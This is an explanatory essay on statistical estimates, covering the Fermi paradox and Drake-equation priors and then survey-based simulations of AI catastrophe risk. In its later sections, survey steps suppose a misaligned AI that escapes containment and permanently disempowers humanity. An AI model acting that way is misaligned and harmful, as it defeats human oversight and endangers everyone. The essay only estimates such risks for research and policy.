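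They divide the galaxy into places that a civilisation could occupy, such as star systems. Civilisations appear at each empty place at some average rate and disappear from occupied ones at another. If ρ is the first rate divided by the second, the numbers appearing and disappearing balance when the occupied fraction is

$$F = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If ρ is log-uniform, the probability density of F is proportional to 1/(F(1 − F)), which is high near 0 and 1 and low in between. For example, if ρ could be anywhere from 10⁻²⁰ to 10²⁰, F has only a 10% chance of being between 1% and 99%. Kipping and Lewis rule out a nearly full galaxy because we see no sign of one, and because Earth itself had no technological civilisation for nearly all of its history. A search could therefore succeed only in a narrow range of F, where civilisations are common enough to find but not so common that we would already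 have noticed them.

The width of the band depends on the lower limit for ρ. For a search of 10,000 stars to succeed, F must be at least about one in 10,000. The chance of that is 20% if ρ is log-uniform between 10⁻²⁰ and 1, but 4% if the lower limit is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Kipping and Lewis think present knowledge gives no sensible lower limit, so their argument supports the two-peaked shape much better than it supports any particular probability. They limit their pessimism to technological civilisations, since a galaxy full of microbes would be compatible with everything astronomers have observed.

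A flat prior doesn't avoid the problem, because a uniform distribution over an expected number strongly favours large values, as *Bayesian approach to SETI* (2018) points out. For instance, a uniform prior from 0 to a million gives a 99.9999% chance that the number is above 1, before any observations.

Max Tegmark spread his credence evenly over orders of magnitude of the distance between civilisations. The radius of the observable universe is only six orders of magnitude larger than that of our galaxy, and the distance between civilisations could be any number of orders of magnitude larger still, so he concluded that we are probably alone in the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues reach a similar but weaker conclusion. They instead set a separate range for each factor in the Drake equation, basing some on scientific evidence and others on the spread of published estimates, so critics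 can dispute specific ranges.

### The number of factors

Another objection is that the method is biased towards an empty galaxy. Most of the fractions in the Drake equation can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so each additional uncertain fraction tends to stretch the lower tail. In the invented example, if an analyst uses a single factor that is uniform between zero and two in a billion, the mean of N is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is only 0.5%. Replacing that factor with nine uniform ones raises that chance to 21%, even though the analyst may have learned nothing new.

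Suppose chemists discover a second way life might begin. This can only make life more likely, but if an analyst responds by widening the range for $f_l$, the median of N may fall. A model that adds the rates of separate routes avoids this error, because an extra route always raises the total.

Both points are good reasons to distrust a long list of loosely chosen ranges. They weaken the 2018 result less, because it doesn't require many uncertain factors. When Sandberg and colleagues fixed every factor except $f_l$ at the most optimistic value in the literature, they still found a 41% chance that N is below 1 and a 32% chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰. The paradox requires a reasonably high lower bound on every factor, so a single factor without one is enough to remove it.

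The best-known argument for such a floor is that life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet's formation, which seems to suggest that it starts easily. But if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers will exist only on planets where life began early, so they would find an early start whether life is common or rare. The paper cites this selection effect as its reason for leaving the range wide.

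### Whether our own existence is evidence

Everyone who has considered the question lives on a planet with a civilisation. Kipping and Lewis think this is useless as evidence, because nobody could have observed anything else. Baak and Snoek disagree, following an argument by Daniel Whitmire. They think we should ask how likely it was, before life began, that any civilisation would arise. Similarly, when a coin has landed heads many times in a row, we judge whether it is fair by asking how likely that run was before the tosses, even though it has already happened.

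They therefore calculate the chance that the observable universe contains at least one civilisation. If the expected number is n, this chance is $1 - e^{-n}$, which falls to 5% when n is 0.051. They reject all lower values of n at 95% confidence. This cut lowers the chance that the expected number is below 1 from 48% to 32% for the galaxy, and from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe. Even if the expected number in the observable universe is exactly 1, there is a 42% chance of at least one more civilisation given that one exists.

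This result depends on counting only the observable universe. Kipping and Lewis note that the whole universe appears to be much larger, so most regions the size of ours could be empty while a few contain somebody. If the universe is large enough, a civilisation will almost certainly arise somewhere even when n is tiny, and its members will see at least one civilisation in their region, their own. Our existence then gives no reason to reject low values of n. Baak and Snoek accept that philosophers and statisticians still dispute their premise. The dispute matters a great deal for the observable universe, but a 32% chance of an empty galaxy would not be surprising.

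### What the silence adds

All of these priors still have to be updated on the fact that nobody has detected another civilisation. By Bayes' theorem, each value of N loses weight according to how unlikely that silence would be if the value were true. The size of the update depends on exactly what people have failed to find, and Sandberg and colleagues tried four versions of it.

| Evidence | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ | Median $f_l$ | Median $L$ in years |
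|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
| No settlers have ever reached us | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 million |

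Searches of nearby stars have little effect on the estimated chance of an empty galaxy, because they would find nothing even if the galaxy were fairly crowded. With 300 billion stars in the Milky Way, N would have to be 300 million for a sample of 1,000 stars to include one civilisation on average. Our own ordinary radio emissions would be detectable from about 59 light years away. If the galaxy is a disc with the dimensions that Prantzos uses, N would have to be about 19 million for us to expect one neighbour within that distance.

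The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence. Most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around 10 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so a single expanding civilisation could have reached us long ago. To raise the probability that N is below 1 from 52% to 99.6%, the absence has to be about 230 times as likely if N is below 1 as it is otherwise. For the ratio to be that high, it must be unlikely that other civilisations never travel or that we have failed to recognise settlers. If there is a 10% chance that we would have seen nothing even in a settled galaxy, the probability falls from 99.6% to about 91%.

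Anyone repeating these calculations should not copy the formulas from the 2018 preprint. For civilisations scattered at random through a galaxy of volume V, the expected number within a distance d is N/V multiplied by the volume of a sphere of radius d. The chance of finding none is therefore

$$P(\text{none within } d \mid N) = e^{-\frac{4}{3}\pi d^3 N/V}$$

The preprint gives one minus this expression, which is the chance of finding at least one. Used as printed, that formula would make silence more likely in a crowded galaxy and move the estimate in the wrong direction. The estimates in the table move in the right direction, so the error is probably only in the text. The printed formula for settlement never falls below two thirds, however large N is, so it could raise 52% to at most 62%. The formula for other galaxies doesn't contain N, so it could not change the distribution of N. The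 published figures must come from other versions, and a supplement does mention alternative settlement models.

A galaxy with other civilisations could also seem silent to us. Prantzos calculates that if there are fewer than 1,000 civilisations in the galaxy, they are typically more than 3,000 light years apart, so an exchange of messages would take thousands of years. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) offers a framework for turning a failed search for signals into limits on the Drake factors, without assuming interstellar travel.

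Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, estimate the probability that a signal from within 500 light years would have reached Earth during the 65 years in which we could have received one. Planets in their model move at random between no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a space age. If the early stages last as long as Earth's did and a space age lasts 1,000 years on average, the probability of contact is 23%. When they instead draw the parameters at random from wide ranges, the median probability is below 42%, and it is below 6% if planets take as long as Earth did to produce a space age.

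These results don't depend on life being extraordinarily rare. In the random draws, the average wait for life to begin ranges from a million to 10 billion years, a span of four orders of magnitude instead of 200. But someone who is unsure of the parameters should use the mean as their probability of contact, and the mean could be well above the median. The model leaves out travel, so it explains why we have heard nothing but not why nobody has visited.

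### A filter in our past or our future

If civilisations that spread across space are rare, something must stop nearly all planets from producing one. The economist Robin Hanson called this the Great Filter. It may be in our past, for example if life almost never begins, or in our future, if civilisations like ours almost always die out or never expand. Some people have taken the lack of any sign of other civilisations as a warning, because the filter may still be ahead of us.

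Sandberg and colleagues think the warning is weak. In their table, the silence cuts the median of $f_l$ by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, but never cuts that of L by much more than half. Evidence of a low product mostly lowers the factor that was most uncertain beforehand. If the logarithms of independent factors follow bell curves, learning that the product is lower than expected reduces each factor's expected logarithm in proportion to its variance. In squared orders of magnitude, the variance is 2,500 for the rate at which life begins, 5.3 for L, and 1.6 for the other five factors together. The rate at which life begins therefore accounts for 99.7% of the reduction. This is only a rough guide, because not all of these distributions are bell curves, but it shows why L changes so little.

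The conclusion depends on the range assumed for $f_l$. If life begins on between 1% and 100% of suitable planets, with a log-uniform distribution, the variance of $\log_{10} f_l$ is only 0.33. About three quarters of the reduction then goes to $L$, and the silence becomes evidence that civilisations don't stay detectable for long. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" acknowledges that its conclusion could change if the uncertainty in the past factors were below seven orders of magnitude, or if $f_c$ were extremely uncertain. A better theory of how life begins could therefore make the silence more worrying, even without new observations of the sky.

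The conclusion also assumes that the factors are independent. If all nine factors in the invented example are always equal, the mean of N rises from 100 to 5,120, and the chance of an empty galaxy rises from 21% to 28%. Linking the factors makes very high and very low products more likely, so it doesn't restore the paradox, but it can reverse what we would infer about our future from a discovery.

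Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested the claim by Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that finding life elsewhere would be bad news. They multiplied three probabilities: that a suitable planet develops primitive life, that primitive life leads to a civilisation like ours, and that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. We see no such visible civilisation, which implies that the product is very small. If astronomers then find primitive life on another planet, the first probability is probably not the small one, which makes it more likely that the last one is small.

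This reasoning held when the three probabilities were independent, whether each was uniform from 0 to 1 or log-uniform from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1. It failed when Verendel and Häggström made all three equal, on the idea that a universe may be generally favourable or hostile to complexity. Finding primitive life then raised the expected value of all three probabilities, including humanity's chance of becoming such a civilisation. Verendel and Häggström consider perfect equality too extreme, but show that the reversal still occurs if a small share of the prior is spread over unequal values.

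Sandberg and colleagues replied by testing two sources of correlation, the spread of life between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilise many planets at once, and found that both had modest effects. Verendel and Häggström had in mind a different source, a general tendency towards complexity that would link the factors themselves. Nobody has measured how strong that link might be.

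## A survey-based simulation of AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. The fund thought that if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, there was a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it. AGI means roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The fund would have counted revising that estimate to below 7% or above 35% as a major change.

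*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest entry by Alex Bates, a health economist who posted as Froolow, surveyed 42 people about a version of the Carlsmith chain. Bates built synthetic estimates from their answers, as Sandberg and colleagues had done for the Drake equation, and got a headline figure of 1.6% for the risk of AI catastrophe. The essay appeared shortly before ChatGPT's release, so it records what a small group thought then and isn't a current estimate. The calculation is still worth studying because the same answers also give 9.7%, 17.3% or 18.7%, depending on how they are averaged.

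### The survey

Bates first searched forum archives for models of AI risk that set out every step and gave each one a probability. He found eleven, which were Carlsmith's original and ten reviews in which other people put their own numbers into the same chain. None quite answered the Future Fund's question, because Carlsmith's chain stops at 2070 and includes the chance that advanced AI gets built. Bates also thought the chain failed to separate an AI that escapes control from one that people deliberately use to do harm. He therefore wrote new questions that assume AGI exists, set no deadline and include a step to exclude deliberate use.

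He recruited respondents through LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose readers are unusually interested in AI risk. Of the 42 who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. In the table, the average for each question is a geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability.

| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
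|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| AI with the intended goals is at first much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
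| This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six averages** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Overall probability, asked directly** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

These averages appear in an earlier PDF of the essay. The remaining figures come from the forum version, which Bates revised to make clear that his headline figure was a geometric mean of odds and covered only AI that escapes human control.

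That restriction matters for the third step. Someone who answers 20% there thinks it 80% likely that somebody will deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task, but the answer still lowers the product in the simulation because intended catastrophes don't count. The averages for the other five steps multiply to 30%. The "low-risk worlds" in the essay therefore have a low risk of one kind of catastrophe, and some may still have a high risk of deliberate catastrophe.

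The fifth step, which Bates calls containment, accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the experts and everyone else. Replacing the experts' 75.9% with the whole group's 57.0% would cut their total from 29.6% to 22.2%. Bates attributes almost all of the gap to this step, which slightly overstates its effect. He also suspects a selection effect, since people who find AI alarming are more likely to spend years becoming expert on it.

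The survey had other weaknesses, most of which Bates points out. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and only some assumed that no other catastrophe would come first. The form accepted only single numbers, although a few respondents explained that they had a distribution with two separate peaks in mind. Bates also changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%.

### The case for 1.6%

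Bates drew one answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. He expected the result to surprise people because he thought nearly everyone who multiplies probabilities relies on a faulty intuition.

Bates explains this with the containment question, where the most common answer was about 60%. If all six steps looked like that, six draws of 60% would multiply to about 5%. Bates points out that draws above and below 60% would not cancel out, because one very low draw keeps the whole product low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% already multiply to 1.3%, and the total stays there even if the last step is 100%. He contrasts this with factory output, where a good Tuesday can make up for a bad Monday.

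He also compares AI catastrophe to a knockout tournament. The best team usually wins a league, because it can lose a few matches and still finish first, but it often fails to win a knockout. In the Carlsmith model, a misaligned AI must win every round to cause a catastrophe.

About 51% of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or higher. Bates therefore concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of this kind of catastrophe is below 3%. He didn't consider that risk negligible, and wrote that he would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow to a stranger if a doctor told him it carried a 1.6% chance of death. He also acknowledged that a pessimist could describe the same results differently, since anyone who learned that we were not in a low-risk world would have to become much more worried.

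Bates is right about how a single low draw affects a product. But the tournament comparison explains why long chains have low totals, not why uncertainty would lower them further. A team whose chance of winning each of six matches is known to be exactly 80% will still win all six only 26% of the time. As in the chain of steps at 30% or 90%, uncertainty doesn't change the mean of the product if each step keeps its own mean.

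### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Bates describes the drop as converting an 18.7% estimate "with no uncertainty" into a 1.6% estimate "with parameter uncertainty". When readers questioned this in the comments, he supplied further figures that can be used to trace where the drop occurs. The table lists them beside an invented survey in which nine out of ten respondents answer 90% at every step and one answers 10%.

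| Calculation | Bates's survey | Invented survey |
|---|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of the odds at each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 38.5% |
| Take the mean at each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 30.4% |
| Multiply random draws, then take the mean | 9.65% | 30.4% |
| Multiply random draws, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 17.9% |

The figure first falls by about half when the mean replaces the geometric mean of the odds at each step. It then barely changes when the simulation replaces the six means with random draws. One reader predicted this, pointing out that the simulated mean had to approach the product of the six means, so finding it didn't require a simulation. Bates checked, got 9.74%, and attributed the small remaining difference to missing answers. The figure then falls by a factor of six when the geometric mean of the odds replaces the mean of the simulated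 products.

Both 18.7% and 1.6% are thus geometric means of odds, the first taken before multiplying and the second after. The order matters so much because the odds scale stretches out probabilities near 0% and 100%. Moving from 99% to 99.99% changes the odds by about the same factor as moving from 50% to 99%. In an example from the essay, three people answer 50%, 99% and 99.99%. The mean is 83.0%, but the geometric mean of the odds is 99.0%. Bates prefers the geometric mean of odds because it reflects how much more confident an answer of 99.99% is than one of 99%, a difference that hardly affects the mean.

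At most of the six steps, the answers lean towards the high end, so this stretching raises the average and therefore the starting figure. The typical step is about 76% by the geometric mean of the odds and 68% by the mean, and over six steps that difference grows to a factor of 1.9. Most of the products of the six steps are small, so the stretching lowers the final figure, because a drop from 1% to 0.01% counts for about as much as a drop from 50% to 1%.

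The four figures differ only because the respondents gave different answers. But their disagreement did not lower the mean, which was about 9.7% both before and after the simulation. That is below the Future Fund's 15% only because these respondents' average answers multiply to less than 15%.

The outcome of the contest depended on the choice of summary. A commenter who worked at the FTX Foundation, but had no part in the judging, argued that someone making bets should use 9.65%. That is between 7% and 35%, so it would not have counted as a major change. The 1.6% figure was below 3%, which the fund had given as an example of a result that would change its direction.

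Another reader used the simulation's results to show that 1.6% was too low to be the overall probability. In 7.6% of the synthetic estimates, the risk was above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percentage points, to the overall probability. Counting the other bands at their lower limits raises the minimum to about 5%.

### Answers that go together

The 9.65% figure also depends on mixing answers from different people, which removes any correlation between one person's answers. Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" to such correlations and said a comment about them was the strongest argument against his approach.

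The commenter imagined two equally credible people, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% probability, so her overall estimate is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is 94%. The mean of their overall estimates is 47%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 0.4%. Drawing each step's probability at random from Aida or Bjorn gives a mean of 2.6%, but 62 of the 64 possible combinations mix their estimates and match neither person's beliefs.

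Bates thought that 0.4% was the better summary, because the mean treats Aida's answer as roughly 1% when it is thousands of times lower. Bates was right about the mean, but the difference has almost no effect on the chance of catastrophe. If one of the two is right and nobody knows which, that chance is nearly 50% whether Aida's figure is 1% or one in a million.

Bates posted a table of correlations between the six questions in his own survey. There were more correlations than chance would produce, but most involved the question about alignment, and he judged it reasonable to assume independence. He also reported that five people gave one answer below 10%, two people gave two such answers, two gave three, and one gave four.

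In total, ten of the 42 respondents gave 19 answers below 10%. If these low answers had been scattered at random across all respondents and the six questions, we would expect about 0.3 people to have three or more. Three people had that many, so low answers clearly went together. Mixing respondents' answers spreads the low ones out, so at least 37% of synthetic estimates contain one, although only 24% of respondents gave one. This accounts for some of the low-risk worlds in the simulation.

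At a reader's suggestion, Bates also multiplied each person's own answers together.

| Summary | Answers mixed between people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

He took this to mean that mixing might have lowered his result by about half, which he didn't consider fatal when the uncertainty covered an order of magnitude. The effect on the mean is the important one here. Mixing a complete set of answers can't change the geometric mean of the probabilities, so the small gap in the bottom row probably has less to do with links than with missing answers and the use of odds. Bates had also approximated the 1.6%, because his computer could not take the 5,000th root of the products. (A reader explained that averaging the logarithms avoids the problem.)

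With each person's answers kept together, the mean is 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%. Missing answers make that figure imprecise too, but it gives the fund no reason to lower its estimate.

### The totals people gave directly

Respondents also estimated the overall probability directly, and the average was 23.2%. Bates compared this with the 18.7% from multiplying the probabilities of the steps and concluded that people's answers were fairly consistent.

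The 23.2% is the geometric mean of the odds for 42 direct estimates of the total risk, so it should be compared with the geometric mean of the odds for the 42 products from the chain, which is 2.3%. By that measure, the direct estimates are ten times as high as the chained ones. A few people gave very low probabilities for one or two steps, which pulls the 2.3% down sharply and may explain some of the gap. Respondents may also have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out, or may not have raised their later answers enough after imagining that the earlier steps had happened. Or the direct estimates may be too high, if going through the steps corrects a tendency to think that something or other will go wrong. Averages alone can't show which of these explanations is right.

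Bates called 1.6% the community's current best guess, but he confirmed in a reply that almost every participant in his survey put the overall risk higher. A commenter pointed to Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, in which the lowest answer from the 44 respondents was 1.9%. The average was between 20% and 40%, depending on the question and the type of average.

In reply, Bates compared this to the Fermi paradox, where nearly every expert had also given high estimates before Sandberg and colleagues pointed out the statistical mistake. But the experts on the Drake equation had estimated the number of civilisations, whereas the paradox depends on the chance that there are none. People who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% have estimated the relevant probability directly, and their answer should already include any doubts about the separate steps.

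Public estimates were still far apart three years later. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of things going really badly with AI at 25%. That month, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Neither claim is directly comparable with the survey, because Amodei's is about a vaguer and probably broader outcome than loss of control, and the book's argument is not a product of six probabilities.

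### Why the Fermi result does not carry over

According to Bates, the method of Sandberg and colleagues suits problems with three features: the estimate multiplies conditional probabilities, the uncertainty about them spans orders of magnitude, and one possible outcome is drastically different from all the others. He argues that AI risk has all three, although the probabilities are less uncertain than some of Drake's factors.

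The list leaves out the feature that produced the Fermi result. With N for the expected number of civilisations and $P_1, \dots, P_6$ for the uncertain probabilities of the six steps, the two quantities of interest are

$$P(\text{empty galaxy}) = E\big[e^{-N}\big], \qquad P(\text{catastrophe}) = E\big[P_1 P_2 \cdots P_6\big]$$

The chance of catastrophe is the mean of the product, so widening the distribution around the same mean doesn't change that chance. In the Drake equation, the chance of an empty galaxy is a nonlinear function of the product, N, and can be high even when the mean of N is enormous.

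Bates explains the Fermi result with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. A commenter on Bates's essay adapted the example to AI. Suppose the toss instead determines whether the probability of catastrophe is 3% or 33%. The mean is 18%, and so is the overall chance of catastrophe, the same as for someone certain of that figure.

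The Fermi effect would return if the question were about many civilisations at once. Suppose 100 of them each face the same risk, and we want the chance that all survive. If the risk is known to be 18%, that chance is about one in 400 million. If the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, the chance is 2.4%, nearly all of it from the case where the risk is 3%. For a single civilisation, which is humanity's situation, the chance of survival is 82% either way.

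The two studies also report similar percentages that mean different things. Sandberg and colleagues found a 52% chance that N is below 1, which is very close to the chance they wanted to know, that we are alone in the galaxy. Bates found that 51% of his synthetic estimates were below 3%, but the chance that humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe would be about 90% in the same simulation.

Astronomers also already know that no alien signals have been found, and are asking whether they should have expected this, while the outcome with AI is still in the future. If humanity survives AGI, that would be only weak evidence that the risk had been low. Starting from Bates's distribution, survival would raise the probability that the risk had been below 3% from 51% to about 55% or 56%.

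### Bates's checks

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* includes several reruns with different inputs. One used only the answers of the 14 self-described experts. Another used the probabilities from Carlsmith and his ten reviewers, with their odds multiplied by 1.5 and the chance of AGI being built set to 100%, so that the total matched the Future Fund's. Bates acknowledged that the factor of 1.5 had no other justification. Both reruns produced a skewed distribution, with a mean close to the fund's estimate and a lower geometric mean of the odds.

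Bates took these results as support for his main argument, and they do show that the skew isn't peculiar to one set of answers. But in both reruns, only about 35% to 40% of the synthetic estimates were below 3%. The full survey narrowly supported the claim that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, but neither of the checks he had planned in advance did.

He also ran the simulation on the unadjusted figures from Carlsmith and the reviewers, and again found that low-risk results were much more common than high-risk ones. This tested the method more than it addressed the contest question, because those figures cover only the period up to 2070 and include the chance that AI never reaches the necessary level.

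To test whether the method itself could create a skew, Bates varied each of Carlsmith's six values by at most 1%. The simulation gave almost exactly the original point estimate, which suggests that the spreadsheet worked as intended. The result also illustrates that the choice between averages hardly matters when the inputs barely vary.

The last of Bates's own checks addressed the complaint that adding more uncertain steps can make any total as small as one likes. He merged two pairs of steps, reasoning that deploying AGI might automatically give it access to powerful resources, and that disempowerment might automatically be a catastrophe. With four steps instead of six, the results of around one in a million disappeared, and low-risk worlds became somewhat less common. The geometric mean of the odds hardly changed, which Bates took as evidence that the details of the chain didn't determine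 his result.

That stability offers only limited reassurance, because the headline figure would have stayed roughly the same even if merging the steps had greatly changed the rest of the distribution. When every respondent answers every question, merging steps can't change the geometric mean of the probabilities, and the geometric mean of the odds is close to it when most products are small.

Removing the most extreme answers did change the headline result. A reader suggested this test because some respondents may have thought little about AI or misunderstood a question. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, or about four at each end, the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, and extremely low results became much rarer. Only the containment step still had answers that differed by an order of magnitude, so the mechanism he had described no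 longer really applied.

He called this an important limitation that he had overlooked, and said he lacked the expertise to judge whether trimming the answers was reasonable. The difference between 1.6% and 7% comes from about eight answers per step, and respondents were not asked to explain their answers.

### The distribution as the main result

When readers objected to the 1.6%, Bates replied that the distribution mattered far more than the choice of average. He weakly preferred the geometric mean of the odds but accepted that the mean was also defensible. He withdrew a footnote on fair betting odds, saying he no longer knew what he had meant by it. He wrote that the judges would be right to pay his work little attention if all he had done was find a new way to average some numbers. He wanted people to see that a middling average could conceal many low-risk worlds and a few very high-risk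 ones, which might call for separate strategies.

This position is stronger than the headline, but it requires the division into worlds to correspond to something real. The commenter from the FTX Foundation showed why with the example of an urn from which the overall chance of drawing a dangerous ball is 10%. One can describe the same 10% in several ways.

| Possible risks, with the chance of each | Overall chance of a dangerous ball | Chance that the risk is below 3% |
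|---|---|---|
| 9.9% (half the time) or 10.1% (half the time) | 10% | 0% |
| 1% (half the time) or 19% (half the time) | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1% (nine times in ten) or 99.1% (one time in ten) | 10% | 90% |

Someone could set up a real two-stage draw to match any of these rows. Unless the reader knows which stages exist, a statement that the risk is "probably below 3%" conveys very little and can't show whether a precaution would help. A precaution that can affect only the second stage is nearly useless in the bottom row, where the first stage almost determines the outcome, but one that can affect the first stage could be most valuable in that row.

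The survey doesn't identify any stages. Suppose a quarter of respondents put the difficulty of alignment near 0% and the rest put it near 100%. They might disagree about a fact of computer science that nobody can alter, or about whether AGI will be available only to well-funded developers with large safety teams, something governments could influence. The answers would look the same in both cases but support very different conclusions about what to do.

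Bates tried to find which steps separate low-risk from high-risk worlds by comparing the synthetic estimates below 3% with those above 35%. The two groups differed most at the containment step and the step about deliberate use, and alignment also helped distinguish them. The step about strong incentives barely did, because nearly everyone gave it a high probability. He concluded that funders should pay for more research on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

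That may be good advice, but the comparison mainly identifies the questions on which these 42 people disagreed. If they were all wrong about a step in the same direction, that step would look uninformative, however much depended on it.

Anyone who accepts the distribution has to accept its high estimates as well as its low ones. The 51% of estimates below 3% contribute at most 1.5 percentage points to the mean of 9.65%, so at least five sixths of the risk comes from the other 49%. If further research ruled out risks below 3%, the probability of catastrophe would rise to between 17% and 20%, higher than the Future Fund's initial figure.

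## Other simulations of AI risk and the effect of model structure

Bates's figures are low partly because his chain leads to catastrophe only if six things all go wrong. Others have simulated the same chain, different harms, and models with a different structure.

### The MTAIR model

In 2023 the MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) published an interactive version of the Carlsmith chain that anyone could run in a web browser. The project built it in Analytica, which displays a model as a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. Users set the six probabilities with sliders, or choose the answers given by Carlsmith or his reviewers. One example setting gives a 0.37% chance of catastrophe, and the project reports a median of 9.15% among the reviewers. A few totals are blank because some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps.

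The model separates two kinds of uncertainty. A single set of six probabilities expresses uncertainty about the outcome. Users can add "meta-uncertainty", a second-order distribution that represents disagreement between experts. For each step, the program puts a logit-normal distribution around the reviewers' median answer, with the same spread in log odds as their answers. Users who doubt their own estimates can apply the same spread to those instead.

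With the reviewers' medians and spread, the model gives a 10% chance that an expert would put the risk above 17%, and a 5% chance that they would put it above 27%. Another plot has half of the distribution below 1%, which the project interprets as a 50% probability that an expert would put the risk below 1%. This interpretation is doubtful because the reviewers' median was 9.15%. The program draws a value for each of the six steps independently, so most of its simulated experts have combinations of answers that no real reviewer gave.

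Users can also widen all six distributions at once. Starting from Carlsmith's values, this lowers the median of the product from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean, so the project called the apparent fall in risk an illusion. The mean falls slightly because the program holds each step's median fixed instead of its mean. Widening a logit-normal around a fixed median pulls its mean towards 50%, so the mean of Carlsmith's 95% step falls and the means of his 40% steps rise. By a new calculation, a standard deviation of 1 in each step's log odds lowers the mean of the product from 5.1% to 4.8%, and a standard deviation of 2 lowers it to about 4.1%.

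The model then combines the chain with outside views, which judge a prediction by the record of similar predictions instead of by its details. Some concern how often people have been right about extinction or about transformative technologies. Another compares advanced AI to a new species that might displace humans. Users rate from 0 to 1 how strongly these views support catastrophe, and choose how much weight to give the chain relative to them. If the model takes an ordinary weighted average, a chain at 5% and an outside view at 1% give 4% when the chain has three times the weight, and 3% when the weights are equal. Participants in a workshop on the model favoured equal weights.

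Those weights are hard to justify with evidence. For example, the many failed predictions of human extinction are weak evidence that the next one will fail, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

### Simulating AI-enabled cybercrime

The research organisation SaferAI has used distributions to model a harm measurable in dollars. It began with a single factor, the chance of success at one step of a cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven experts estimated how this chance would rise as language models solved harder test problems. Later that year, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a general method for estimating the probability that yearly damage exceeds a given sum. They intend it to cover loss of control over AI as well, but have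 tested it mainly on cybercrime.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. For each, the expected yearly loss is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The model calculates the probability of success from a chain of conditional steps. Where either of two techniques would be enough for a step, it uses the probability that at least one works, which is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) if they are independent.

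Each model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each one's distribution depends on the quantities that point to it. Here the factors depend on an AI system's scores on two cybersecurity tests. The computer starts with a score, then draws the factors from the distributions for that score.

Nine experts supplied the numbers for one of the nine models, on ransomware attacks against small businesses. For each factor, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each person had to give about 50 such sets of numbers, so for the other eight models the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

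Murray and colleagues treated each best guess as a mode. They fitted beta distributions to probabilities and PERT distributions to quantities such as the number of attackers. A PERT distribution is a beta stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If its mode is m, its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

In each round, the simulation takes every factor from a single expert, whereas Bates's method would have mixed answers from different experts.

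In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss above a baseline without useful AI. In the other two the expected loss fell, partly because the language model's estimates allowed for the possibility that AI tools would hinder attackers. The language model also tended to replace wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, which can lower a mean even when the best guess rises. For example, a baseline with a minimum of 1, a mode of 2 and a maximum of 20 has a mean of 4.8. A new estimate with a minimum of 2, a mode of 3 and a maximum of 5 has a mean of 3.2, which is a third lower even though the best guess is 50% higher.

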